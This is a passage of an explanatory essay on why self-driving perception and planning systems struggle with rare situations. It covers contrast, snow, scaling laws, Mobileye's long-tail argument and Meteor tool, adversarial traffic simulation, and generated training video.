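Large vision-language models still have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading associations found in real images, and even the leading models often followed them. Further training reduced the problem but lowered overall performance. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) still described models that rely on the background when the object is unclear or missing.

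### Pale objects on pale backgrounds

Tesla's account of the Williston crash involved a lack of contrast, which affects the image before the software tries to recognise anything in it. The closest measurements concern pedestrians. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) sorted driving scenes into three levels of contrast and counted how many pedestrians each detector missed. One detector, YOLOX, missed about 6 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women in the highest-contrast scenes, and about 14 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women in the lowest. Other detectors showed no clear pattern. The researchers sorted existing scenes instead of altering the contrast, so something else about the low-contrast scenes may have caused the misses.

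Camera engineers test the sensor separately. *Contrast detection probability* (2019) describes a measure of how reliably a camera detects a difference in brightness, independent of the software that processes its images. IEEE's *Standard for Automotive System Image Quality* now sets out test methods for contrast, flare and dynamic range, the span of brightness a camera can record at once.

A large object should remain detectable at very low contrast. Suppose a trailer gives a brightness reading of 1,000 and the sky behind it 1,010, with random noise of about 10 in each pixel. Comparing two neighbouring pixels can't show where the trailer ends, but averaging 100 pixels on each side cuts the noise to about 1, and the difference of 10 stands out. If both surfaces are brighter than the camera's maximum, however, every pixel records the same value, and neither averaging nor training can recover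 the edge. Whether a bright sky hides a trailer therefore depends heavily on the camera's dynamic range and exposure.

A polarising filter might add contrast that colour and brightness don't provide. Fierce Sensors' *Improving Object Discrimination For Autopilots* describes an attempt to photograph a white paint sample against a white sky through such a filter. The results were mixed and depended on which part of the sky was behind the sample.

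### Snow, fog and misleading averages

Falling snowflakes create false lidar points by reflecting the laser, hide objects behind them, and weaken the light that gets through. Snow also settles on the road and on the sensors, according to *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020). The dataset, known as CADC, contains just over 20 km of winter driving around Waterloo, Ontario.

Detectors trained only on clear-weather data do badly in snow. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), lidar detectors trained on KITTI, a German dataset recorded in clear weather, scored 6.8 for cars on the Canadian snow data, while detectors trained on the snow data scored 47.9. For pedestrians, the scores were 11.2 and 41.6. Training on both datasets together gave 32.6 for cars, well below the score from training on snow data alone.

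The two datasets differ in their lidar sensors as well as in snow. KITTI's lidar had 64 laser channels and CADC's had 32, so the same car would look different in each one's data even on a dry day. Some of the gap is probably due to the sensors.

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five detectors trained in clear weather on lidar scans from Michigan, sorted by the amount of falling snow. Contrary to expectation, all five found cars more accurately as the snow got heavier. The same trend appeared in the CADC dataset, which they analysed separately after retraining the detectors for its sensor. An earlier study that mixed data from several sensors had reported drops of up to 50 per cent in heavy snow.

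Yang and Bos then used a filter to delete the snowflakes from the scans. This raised scores on the Michigan data by an average of 6.7 points, so the flakes did interfere with detection. Yet scores still rose with snowfall, apparently because cars in the snowiest scans returned more laser points, although they were no closer. Glossy paint can reflect a laser beam away from the lidar, while a layer of snow makes the car slightly larger and scatters light in all directions, including back to the lidar. The evidence is a correlation across recorded drives, not a controlled experiment. It also covers only cars, and a pedestrian may not collect enough snow to become easier to detect.

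Snow causes a different problem for cameras because it changes the background. *First qualitative observations on deep learning vision model YOLO and DETR* (2023) ran general-purpose detectors on Austrian winter roads. The detectors found cars fairly well but also detected trains, people and ships that were not there. The paper suggests the white surroundings were the most likely cause. In one of Boreiko and colleagues' scenes, a detector labelled a partly hidden sports car on a snowy street as a boat. One possible reason is that photographs of boats often show a wide, pale and nearly empty surface around them, but neither group tested this.

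The effect of bad weather on detection varies greatly between camera studies. Among the earlier studies that Ponn and colleagues review, one found that it lowered detection scores by about 3 per cent and another by 27 per cent. The effect of fog is simpler, because fog removes information. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), a camera detector's confidence score for a vehicle came close to its dry-weather level only at short range.

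### Confident mistakes

The overconfidence that Koopman warns about comes partly from the way a network divides confidence among its labels. The network first computes a raw score for each label, then converts the scores into shares of 100 per cent with a function called softmax:

share for a label = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

An ordinary lorry might score 5 for "lorry", 1 for "bus" and 0 for "background", which gives "lorry" a share of 98 per cent. An overturned lorry that matches everything less well might score 3, −1 and −2. The conversion to shares depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same, so "lorry" still gets 98 per cent even though nothing matched well.

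A network's confidence gives some indication of whether its label is right. In Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, Inception-v3's median confidence was 0.41 when it was right and 0.21 when it was wrong. But a car that treated anything below 0.7 as unfamiliar would still have accepted many wrong labels. AlexNet gave a wrong label with more than 0.7 confidence to 48 per cent of the random poses of the seven objects that the researchers had set aside, and to 33 per cent after extra training.

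Raising the confidence cut-off also makes a detector miss real objects. In one poorly lit street image in *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a detector with an 80 per cent cut-off missed two people in the middle of the road.

Out-of-distribution detectors try to recognise unfamiliar objects more directly. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) gives the examples of a dead animal on the road and an object flying towards the car, neither of which is on a typical list of labels. *UNCOVER* (2024) adds an extra label for objects outside the usual categories and also predicts which parts of the image contain objects. This is meant to let the car brake in an emergency even if the system can't identify the obstacle. As with any braking threshold, making the detector more sensitive reduces missed obstacles but increases unnecessary braking.

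Flagging an object as unfamiliar is also only a partial solution. A car approaching an overturned bus still needs to estimate the bus's size, position and movement to avoid it safely.

### From one image to a collision

Most of these experiments score single images, but a self-driving car records many images of each obstacle and can recover from a brief miss. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyzes a case with a stopped car ahead. The software keeps tracking the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses then lead to a crash.

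A detector that misses a trailer lying across the road in one image will probably miss it in the next, because the trailer's shape and surroundings stay the same. Misses caused by pose, colour or background are therefore not independent, which makes a long run of them more likely. If each miss were independent and had a probability of 10 per cent, the probability of 14 in a row would be 1 in 100 trillion.

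In *PaniCar* (2025), researchers mounted emergency lights on a white, a silver, a yellow and a red car and filmed each from five metres away. Whatever the car's colour, a detector's confidence rose and fell as the lights flashed. A detector might therefore miss a parked police car for a few images at a time. Under the tracking rule above, each new detection would reset the count, so the system would drop the car only if the detector missed it in nine images in a row.

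## How much rare-case error falls as training data grows

Training on upside-down buses made AlexNet much better at recognising those particular buses. A company with a large fleet can record far more scenes than a laboratory can render, so one plan is to keep recording until the training data contain enough examples of every situation. Whether this works depends on how quickly errors fall as the data grow, and on whether errors in rare situations fall as fast as the average error.

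### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that dangerous moments contain most of what a network needs to learn about safety but are very rare in ordinary driving data. They write that methods for handling unbalanced data, such as showing the network rare classes more often, usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, whereas the imbalance in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to one. The problem also grows as the car improves, because a safer car gets into fewer dangerous situations to learn from.

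In practice, a training program adjusts the network after each batch of examples, using the average of the changes computed from each example. Suppose one example in a million is dangerous and each batch holds 500 examples. Only about one batch in 2,000 will contain a dangerous example, and that example will have a weight of only 1/500 in the average.

Liu and Feng analyse a case in which individual ordinary examples push the network in different directions, but the pushes cancel out on average. Their scatter still makes the average unreliable. If p is the share of examples that are dangerous, averaging over all examples gives at least 1/p times as much variance (a measure of scatter) as counting only the dangerous ones. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with "rarity", but they define rarity as a logarithm, so the variance is proportional to 1/p.

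If the push from a single example is one unit, the useful part of the average push is about p, and the random error after n examples is about 1/√n. The useful part exceeds the error only when n passes 1/p², which is a trillion examples if p is one in a million. Counting only the dangerous examples reduces the random error to √(p/n), so a million examples in total are enough.

To do that, engineers would have to know which examples are dangerous, and Liu and Feng acknowledge that this is hard to define. Their result also assumes that an ordinary example changes the network as much as a dangerous one, which is roughly true only early in training. As the network learns ordinary driving, its errors on ordinary examples shrink, so those examples should change it less and less. The curse would then weaken during training, unless ordinary driving keeps producing errors that training can't remove.

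Liu and Feng also say that it doesn't matter whether dangerous events form a long tail, only that they are rare. That is right for any single type of event, but the total error depends on how many types there are at each level of rarity. This is why Koopman's two cars had such different prospects.

### Half a million hours of driving

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, measured how Waymo's models improve with scale. They used 447,000 hours of recorded human driving, covering 5.6 million miles. Each model took five seconds of traffic and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. It was scored by its loss, which was lower when the model had assigned more probability to what actually happened.

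The team trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The loss, a measure of error, fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing cut it by about the same proportion. To make the best use of more computing, a developer should increase the model's size as the 0.63 power of computing and the number of training examples as the 0.44 power. Ten times the computing calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. The researchers describe this as growing model size 1.5 times as fast as data.

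The curve began to flatten at the largest training budgets, and a power law plus a constant fitted it better than a power law alone. The constant may reflect real unpredictability, since nobody can always foresee whether another driver will turn. Baniodeh and colleagues think the more likely causes are the limited dataset, overlapping examples and the simplified description of each scene.

Lower loss also went with better driving in a closed-loop test, where the model controlled a simulated car for 30 seconds. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as computing increased, although the researchers say the range they tested was too narrow to establish a power law for this measure.

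None of these results isolates rare situations. Suppose a situation takes up one second in a million, and the model's loss there is 10 instead of the usual 2. Bringing that loss down to 2 would lower the average by 0.000008, too little to see on the graph. The team chose varied and interesting scenes for the closed-loop test, but the test's failure count combines collisions with excessive caution. The models also started from objects that perception had already detected, so the study can't show whether more data would help a car notice a white trailer.

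Even 5.6 million miles of driving contain few rare events. At the 2013 American crash rate, human drivers would have had about 11 reported crashes over that distance. A hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles would have about a 5 per cent chance of appearing.

Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which left more computing for training on examples. They suspect that driving models need the extra examples partly to learn less common manoeuvres. Some of those examples may be easier to collect, because models can also learn from the movements of other road users. When the team trained models only on those movements, ten miles of this data were as useful as two to three miles of recordings that included the Waymo car's own driving.

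### Where imitation stopped improving

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares imitation learning with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns from a score for the results. Both methods used nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset. The table gives the rate of collisions with other vehicles in simulated scenes the models had not seen.

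| Training scenes | Imitation learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.3% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 6.0% |
| 5,000 | 7.3% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% | 2.3% |
| 20,000 | 6.0% | Not trained |
| 40,000 | 7.1% | Not trained |
| 80,000 | 7.3% | Not trained |

Imitation learning's collision rate levelled off at around 20,000 training scenes. The slight rise after that is within the variation between repeated training runs. Reinforcement learning reached less than half that rate with half as many scenes.

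The comparison is less lopsided than it looks. The reinforcement-learning model got a billion steps of simulated practice from its 10,000 scenes, so it had more experience than the number of scenes suggests. The imitation model had only 1.4 million parameters at every data size, and a small model may stop improving because it lacks the capacity to learn more. Waymo's team enlarged its models along with the data. Jeon and colleagues also left out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses. Neither model was close to roadworthy, since a car that collided in 2.3 per cent of nine-second drives would crash about every six and a half minutes.

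The researchers trained simple classifiers to extract, from a model's internal values, its predictions of where nearby vehicles would go. For the imitation model, extra data improved these predictions mainly for vehicles driving straight and other easy cases. The predictions improved less for turning vehicles, and only slightly and erratically for reversing vehicles, which made up under 1 per cent of the data. Before a collision, the vehicle involved stood out clearly only in the last second, too late to avoid it.

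The researchers then changed the model's internal values to correct some wrong predictions, and its planned path often became safer, so the planner could apparently have planned safely if the predictions had been right. This is fairly direct evidence that, at least in small models, more recordings mostly improve what the model already does well.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues argue in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) that more recordings won't remove some weaknesses of imitation. Competent drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A model that makes a small steering error ends up in a position slightly different from those in its data, where it is likely to make a larger error. Because the model learns from recordings, its training never includes the results of its own actions.

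*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports a similar gap. As the training data grew, the error in matching human paths closely followed a power law, but closed-loop driving did not keep improving. Waymo's closed-loop results did improve with scale, so levelling off isn't inevitable. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute this improvement to their simple design and to enlarging the model and data together. They also note that raising the share of long-tail scenes brought significant gains in the 2024 study.

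### Mobileye's signal-to-noise argument

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (May 2026), Mobileye leaders Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offered a mathematical reason why rare cases might improve so slowly. They start from the fact that a driver often has several safe choices, while a recording shows only one. A car approaching a slow lorry could change lanes or stay behind it. A network may correctly learn that both are equally likely, but each new recording still pushes it towards whichever choice that driver made, and no amount of learning removes this kind of error.

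They study an imaginary network that sorts inputs into two classes. Ninety per cent of the inputs belong to one common type, which is equally likely to have either label. The other 10 per cent belong to many rare types, each with a fixed label. The rare types follow a Zipf distribution, so the probability of the i-th most common one is proportional to i^−β. The tenth type is 100 times rarer than the first when β = 2, but only about 18 times rarer when β = 1.25, so the rarest types make up much more of the total probability at the lower value.

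Consider one rare type with probability p, and the adjustable number in the network that determines its label. In T training examples the type appears about pT times, and each appearance moves the number in the right direction:

signal ≈ pT

Meanwhile, the coin-toss examples push the network one way and then the other. These pushes mostly cancel, but T random pushes typically leave a net drift of about √T. If the inputs have d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each push falls in the direction that matters for this rare type:

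noise ≈ √(T/d)

Dividing the first by the second gives

signal ÷ noise ≈ p√(Td)

The network learns the type reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which requires

T ≈ 1/(d p²)

For example, if d is 1,000 and p is one in a million, the network needs a billion examples, and it will see the rare type about 1,000 times before it has learned it. A type ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many examples. The calculation based on Liu and Feng's result also gives 1/p², for the same reason. The useful push shrinks in proportion to p, while the scatter from everything else doesn't.

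The next step is to add up the error over all the rare types. After T examples the network has learned the types down to some rank i and none beyond it. The remaining error, ε, is the total probability of the unlearned types, which is proportional to i^(1−β). The type at rank i has a probability proportional to i^−β, so in terms of the error, p is proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting this into the formula for T, with d fixed, gives

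ε ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β))

With β = 2, the error falls as T^−0.25, and halving it takes 16 times as much data. With β = 1.25, it falls as T^−0.1, and halving it takes about 1,000 times as much. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that simply collecting more data has diminishing returns, but they don't conclude that end-to-end learning can't work.

### How far the argument applies to driving

The argument combines two effects, a heavy tail and random labels. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) analyzes the tail alone, for a learner that needs to see each type only once. The error then falls as T^(−(β−1)/β), where the exponent is exactly twice as large as it is with random labels. A heavy tail is therefore enough to make learning slow, and random labels make it slower. In the earlier example of ever rarer layers of hazards, where β is about 1.43, halving the rate of surprises took ten times the miles.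 With random labels, it would take a hundred times the miles.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows that when all types are equally common, so that there is no tail, error falls exponentially rather than as a power law. The value of β for driving therefore matters a great deal, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't estimate it. They call β = 2 a moderate tail, like that of natural language, and give 1.25 only as an example of a heavier one.

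The least realistic assumption behind the formula is that the rare types are unrelated. The labels may be entirely random, so learning one type can't help with another. On the road, though, a sofa, a mattress and a fallen ladder all call for much the same response. If a network learned to treat 100 equally rare types as one, the group would be 100 times as common as each member, and by the formula the network would need only one ten-thousandth as much data.

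Real networks do share some of what they learn, but often less than a person would, as AlexNet's small gain on new rotated objects suggests. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) also gives Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua some support. In its mathematical model of language, a network can't deduce rare features from common ones and needs more data to learn them. But how fast the network gets better at predicting the next word depends on how much text it needs to detect relationships between distant words, not on these rare features. Since other mechanisms can also cause slow progress in language models, such progress is poor evidence for noise from random labels.

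The derivation also has a gap. Each unit in the imaginary network outputs zero when its input is below a threshold. In the solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, the units that recognise rare types output zero for common inputs. Ordinary training doesn't adjust a unit's incoming connections while its output is zero, so the coin tosses would add no noise to those connections then. But the calculation assumes that noise builds up throughout training. To justify this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would need to show that the units stay active on common inputs for most of training, and they haven't shown this.

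The derivation also assumes stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training method, in which each step is proportional to the average push. Most large networks, including Waymo's, use a version of Adam, which rescales the step for each number according to its recent pushes. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) proves that in a simple case plain gradient descent learns rare classes more slowly than common ones, while a simplified version of Adam learns both at the same rate. The penalty for rarity therefore depends partly on the training method. But the proof leaves out random labels, so it doesn't show that Adam would overcome the noise.

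For the same reason, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua overstate their result when they call it "fundamental information-theoretic limits". Each rare type in their example has a fixed label. A program that stored the first example of each type would get every later one right, so the information is in the data after a single appearance. They have described a weakness of one way of extracting that information.

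### Ten million times the data, not 10^20

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use language models to show how serious the problem is. They write that under the "Chinchilla law," error falls as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent below 0.1. Even with an exponent of 0.1, cutting the error a hundredfold takes 100^(1/0.1), or 10^20, times as much data, which is more than any company could collect.

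The Chinchilla study did not publish that exponent. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which takes its nickname from a model the researchers built, fitted this formula to more than 400 language models:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 1.69 is a floor set by the unpredictability of text itself. The last term is the error due to limited data. Because its exponent is 0.28, cutting that term a hundredfold takes 100^(1/0.28), or about 10^7, times as much data.

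Even that figure may be too high. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the study's data from one of its graphs and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit gives an exponent of 0.366, so a hundredfold cut takes about 300,000 times as much data.

The figure below 0.1 probably comes from an older study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives that study's data exponent as about 0.095. The two studies conflict less than the gap between their exponents implies, because the exponent depends on how the fit treats the floor. For a very large model, the Chinchilla formula gives a total loss of 2.93 after a billion tokens and 2.34 after 10 billion. A power law fitted to those totals, with no floor, has an exponent of about 0.10. But that power law can't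 be used to predict a hundredfold cut in loss, because the total never falls below its floor of 1.69.

A driving model's loss also has a floor, partly because the model can't predict which of two safe options a human driver will choose. The car can become safer without reducing that part of the loss.

The table compares these exponents with those from theory. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calculated one of the theoretical exponents, for Wikipedia text, from the statistics of the text alone.

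| Basis | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipf tail with β = 2, no noise | 0.5 | 4 times | 10^4 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' fit | 0.366 | 7 times | 3 × 10^5 times |
| Published Chinchilla fit | 0.28 | 12 times | 10^7 times |
| Mobileye argument, β = 2 | 0.25 | 16 times | 10^8 times |
| Zipf tail with β = 1.25, no noise | 0.2 | 32 times | 10^10 times |
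| Statistics of Wikipedia text | 0.185 | 42 times | 6 × 10^10 times |
| Mobileye argument, β = 1.25 | 0.1 | 1,000 times | 10^20 times |

Correcting the exponent cuts the claimed data requirement by a factor of 10 trillion, but simply recording more driving is still impractical. Ten million times Waymo's 447,000 hours is about 4.5 trillion hours, or more than 500 hours for every person alive. Halving the error is more realistic, since it would take 12 times Waymo's data, or about 5.4 million hours.

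The language figures measure how well a model predicts text, and Waymo's loss measures how well a model predicts traffic, so none of these exponents shows how quickly crashes fall as data grows. If a car passes a parked van on the left where the human driver waited, that counts as a prediction error even though it does no harm. Another car could match the human in nearly every second of the test and then drive under a trailer. Cutting crashes a hundredfold might take far more or far less than 10^7 times the data, and the amount would probably differ between a type of crash that happens every day and one that happens once a decade.

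Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Mobileye competes with companies that rely on large end-to-end networks, and the essay ends by recommending Meteor, Mobileye's method for avoiding the problem. That is a good reason to check the one figure that makes the problem look hopeless, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

### What can change the rate

An exponent describes a particular combination of data, model and training task, and developers can change all three. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveVLA-W0*, changed the task. A recording of a human driver's path gives a network only a few numbers to learn from at each moment, so they also trained their network to predict future camera images, which contain far more detail. They used 70 million images, with extra dangerous events, and tested the network on 100 difficult scenes. Adding data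 helped more when the network also had to predict images, and the advantage grew with the size of the dataset. Images also record what the rest of the traffic did, so training on them may be less affected by the ambiguity in the driver's own choice.

Choosing data more carefully can also help. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided driving data into categories and estimated a separate scaling curve for each. They then repeatedly added data from the category with the largest estimated improvement. Their method beat other ways of selecting data on a score for obeying driving rules, with up to 80 per cent less data. Because that score is an average, handling very rare hazards better barely changes it, so the method could rank categories containing them too low.

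Some added examples of rare events help more than others. *OpenLongTail* (2026) converted ordinary single-camera videos into training data for cars with several cameras, which made driving models more robust in simulated long-tail events. The benefit depended on how closely the added videos matched the test situations, and simply adding more videos was less efficient.

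## Collecting, simulating and reasoning about rare cases

If recording more driving helps only slowly, developers can search their existing recordings for the few useful clips or create artificial ones. They can also try to give the car enough general knowledge to handle situations it has no examples of. Several companies now combine these approaches.

### Searching a fleet's recordings

A large fleet records far more than people can watch, so software has to pick out the unusual moments. In *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at UCLA and the driverless-car company Motional cut Motional's driving logs into 30-second clips. They gave the front-camera video to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, which assigned each clip to a type, such as roadworks or poor visibility, and rated its difficulty from 1 to 10. People checked the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed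 82 per cent of them as long-tail situations. The finished dataset has 20,000 clips from four American cities.

The 82 per cent is the share of the clips the model picked that were right. People checked only those clips, so the figure doesn't measure how many rare situations the model missed.

The researchers also kept a clip only if something unusual had made the car brake, stop, yield or change lanes. This rule sensibly excludes the many strange sights that don't matter to a driver, but it also excludes hazards that the car failed to detect. A recording of the Williston Tesla's last ten seconds before impact would not have qualified, because the car held its speed and lane.

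### Training on the worst class of failure

Mobileye's tool Meteor starts from the network's mistakes instead of from unusual scenes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) present it in *Driving The Long Tail* as their answer to the signal-to-noise problem they describe in their companion essay.

Meteor is an AI agent that can search an index of millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model has described every clip in the index in about 120 words and scored the scene's visibility, rarity and complexity. The agent looks at a mistake that the current network made on its training data and proposes a cause in words. In one of Mobileye's examples, the network seemed to rank a shape highly as a person only if the head, torso and legs were visible, so it underrated people who were partly out of view.

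The agent then writes search queries, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", and collects the clips that match. If the network does significantly worse on these clips than on average, Meteor accepts the class of failure as real and sends the clips to the training program. When the index holds too few examples, a video generator makes more and can vary them by adding darkness, rain or snow.

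Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this method scenario boosting. It gives training a different goal. Ordinary training adjusts the network to minimise its average loss:

minimise over θ: E<sub>(x,y)~D</sub> [ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(x), y)]

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, and f<sub>θ</sub> is the network with its adjustable numbers θ. The loss ℓ measures the error, and E is the average over the training distribution D. Scenario boosting minimises the loss on the worst class of situation instead:

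minimise over θ: max<sub>s</sub> E<sub>(x,y)~G(s)</sub> [ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(x), y)]

In this formula, s is a class the agent has named, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and G(s) is the source of its variants, both recorded and generated. The formula now takes the average within each class, and the maximum picks the class with the highest average.

Suppose a fallen motorcyclist lies in the road in one clip out of a million. The network's loss is 5 on such clips and 0.01 on ordinary ones. Eliminating the error on the motorcyclist would lower the average loss by 0.000005. Improving every ordinary clip by 1 per cent would lower it by 0.0001, which is 20 times as much, so ordinary training puts little weight on the motorcyclist. Under scenario boosting, the motorcyclist's class has a loss of 5, so training focuses on it next.

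Averaging the loss within a class protects the method from bad labels. Classic boosting gives extra weight to individual examples that the network gets wrong, so a single mislabelled picture can distort training. If one picture out of 100 variants has a wrong label and a loss of 10, while the others each have a loss of 0.05, the class average is only about 0.15 and Meteor will leave the class alone.

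But averaging doesn't remove real ambiguity. Suppose half of all drivers overtake a stopped dustcart and half wait behind it. A network that correctly gives each choice a 50 per cent probability will have an average loss of about 0.69 on this class, however many variants it trains on. Once every other class has a lower loss, the method will keep selecting the dustcart, although there is nothing left to learn. Mobileye's detailed example avoids this problem because it involves recognising people, which normally has one right answer. The objective also ignores how often a class occurs, so an aeroplane on the road, from Mobileye's gallery of rare scenes, can count for as much as a pedestrian stepping off a bus.

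### Failures without a name

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that the agent can name. This definition makes the method practical but limits what Meteor can find.

A network may fail on a mixture of shadow, distance and texture that has no name. If the agent describes such a failure loosely, its queries will return many clips that lack the real cause. The network will perform about as well on those clips as usual, so Meteor will wrongly classify a real weakness as a fluke.

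A wrong explanation can also pass the test. A search for people with hidden legs might return mostly people standing very close to the car. If their closeness causes the network's errors, its loss on those clips will be high, and Meteor will wrongly identify hidden legs as the cause. Retraining may still help because the clips contain the real problem, but the engineers will be wrong about what they fixed.

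The index also supports searches by numerical similarity, which could group failures that look alike before anyone has named them. This would work only if the indexing model and the driving network represent the same scenes as similar.

Meteor also needs a failure to examine before it can begin. It could easily have identified the problem with yellow clothing that Koopman's team found if the data had included somebody wearing yellow. If a type of hazard is missing from the data, the network makes no recorded mistakes on it, so the video generator gets no request for videos of it.

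Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say the long tail is huge but "enumerable" with the right tools. Mobileye could test this by counting how many new failures on the road don't fit any class Meteor has already named. The essay clearly describes a plausible method, but it doesn't show how well the method works because it gives neither this count nor error rates from before and after retraining.

### Traffic that looks for weaknesses

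Engineers can make dangerous events as common as they like in a simulator. To estimate how often the car would crash on a real road, they then have to correct for having made those events more common.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the software crashes in one of every 100 such cut-ins. The software then crashes once per 10 million encounters, and an ordinary simulation would need about a billion encounters to record 100 crashes. Now suppose the engineers make one encounter in ten a dangerous cut-in, which is 10,000 times the natural rate. They will see about 100 crashes in 100,000 encounters. If they count each crash as 1/10,000 of a crash, they get the same estimated crash rate with one ten-thousandth of the simulated driving.

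This technique is called importance sampling. The correction is only as accurate as the engineers' knowledge of real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as they assumed, the true crash rate is three times their estimate. The simulation also leaves out any kind of crash that its vehicles can't cause.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) cites Feng and colleagues (2023) among researchers who have sped up the discovery of rare events. It criticizes such methods because they often only test a driving system, and proposes a method called ADV-0 that also trains it. In ADV-0, one program drives the car and another controls a nearby vehicle, choosing movements that the driving program handles badly.

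For each traffic scene, the attacking program proposes several paths for its vehicle. A quick geometric calculation compares each path with the car's recent responses and estimates the score that the driving program would get. The attacker favours paths that lead to low scores, and the ideal probability of choosing a path is proportional to

probability of the path in ordinary traffic × e<sup>−score/τ</sup>

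The number τ sets how far the attacker may depart from ordinary traffic. Suppose a normal lane change has a probability of 99 per cent and gives the driving program a score of 10, while an aggressive cut-in has a probability of 1 per cent and gives it a score of 2. The attacker would choose the cut-in about 97 per cent of the time with τ at 1, but only about 7 per cent of the time with τ at 4. The first factor keeps the attacker from relying on movements that no real driver would make.

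The driving program then trains against these attacks, the attacker trains against the improved driving program, and the cycle repeats. Earlier methods often used a fixed set of attacks, which became less useful as the program learned to handle them. They also tended to reward the attacker only for collisions, while ADV-0 rewards it for anything that lowers the driving program's overall score, including forcing the car off the road. The paper reports that programs trained this way were better at handling dangerous scenes that were not in their training.

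ADV-0 varies how other vehicles move, not what they look like. It could prepare a car for a lorry that pulls out late, but the car would still need cameras and software that detect the side of a trailer.

### A truck full of trees

Video generators can vary appearance as well. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a generator on a truck carrying large trees, whose branches hide almost all of the vehicle from behind. The researchers, from the Chinese company Meituan and two research institutions, had found fewer than five clips of such a truck in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

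M4World is a driving world model, a network that generates what a car's sensors would record as the car and the traffic around it move. The user supplies a map, the car's path and a description of the weather. Each nearby object also needs a three-dimensional box, a category, an example picture and a short text. The model starts with random noise and removes it in steps to produce matching video for several cameras and a lidar scan.

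After training on ordinary driving, the model still could not draw very rare objects reliably, so the researchers gave it a few hundred rounds of extra training. Half the examples showed the tree truck and half showed ordinary traffic. To preserve the model's ability to draw everything else, they left the original network unchanged and trained only a small set of added numbers.

The adapted model generated 500 ten-second clips of tree trucks in varied scenes. The researchers added these to 50,000 real clips, trained an object detector on the mixture, and compared it with a detector trained on the real clips alone.

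| Training data | Tree trucks detected | Score on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 50,000 real and 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The test contained 99 labelled views of tree trucks, so the percentages correspond to 1 and 69 detections. This is a large improvement for a 1 per cent increase in data, and good evidence that a detector can learn something useful about a real object from artificial video.

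However, the 99 views probably show the same handful of trucks many times over, since so few real clips were available, and these may include trucks the generator learned from. The comparison also lacks a detector trained on the few real clips repeated many times, which would show how much the variety in the generated data helped.

Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the gain extends to other vehicles. The generated clips left the score on ordinary traffic unchanged, so they did no harm there but brought no general benefit. A better test would use lorries loaded with hay or scaffolding, which hide the vehicle's outline in a similar way. AlexNet improved only slightly on rotated objects it had not been trained on, which is a reason to be cautious about expecting the gain to extend.

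If the gain doesn't carry over to other rare objects, a company will have to repeat the procedure for each one. For 10,000 types, at 500 clips each, it would need 5 million generated clips, 100 times the number of real clips in this experiment. A detector trained on that mixture might do worse in ordinary traffic. The company would also need a few real clips or a good picture of each type. Cheng and colleagues demonstrated a shortcut in which the user edits a rare vehicle into the first frame and the model continues the video, but they did not test whether clips made this way improve a detector.

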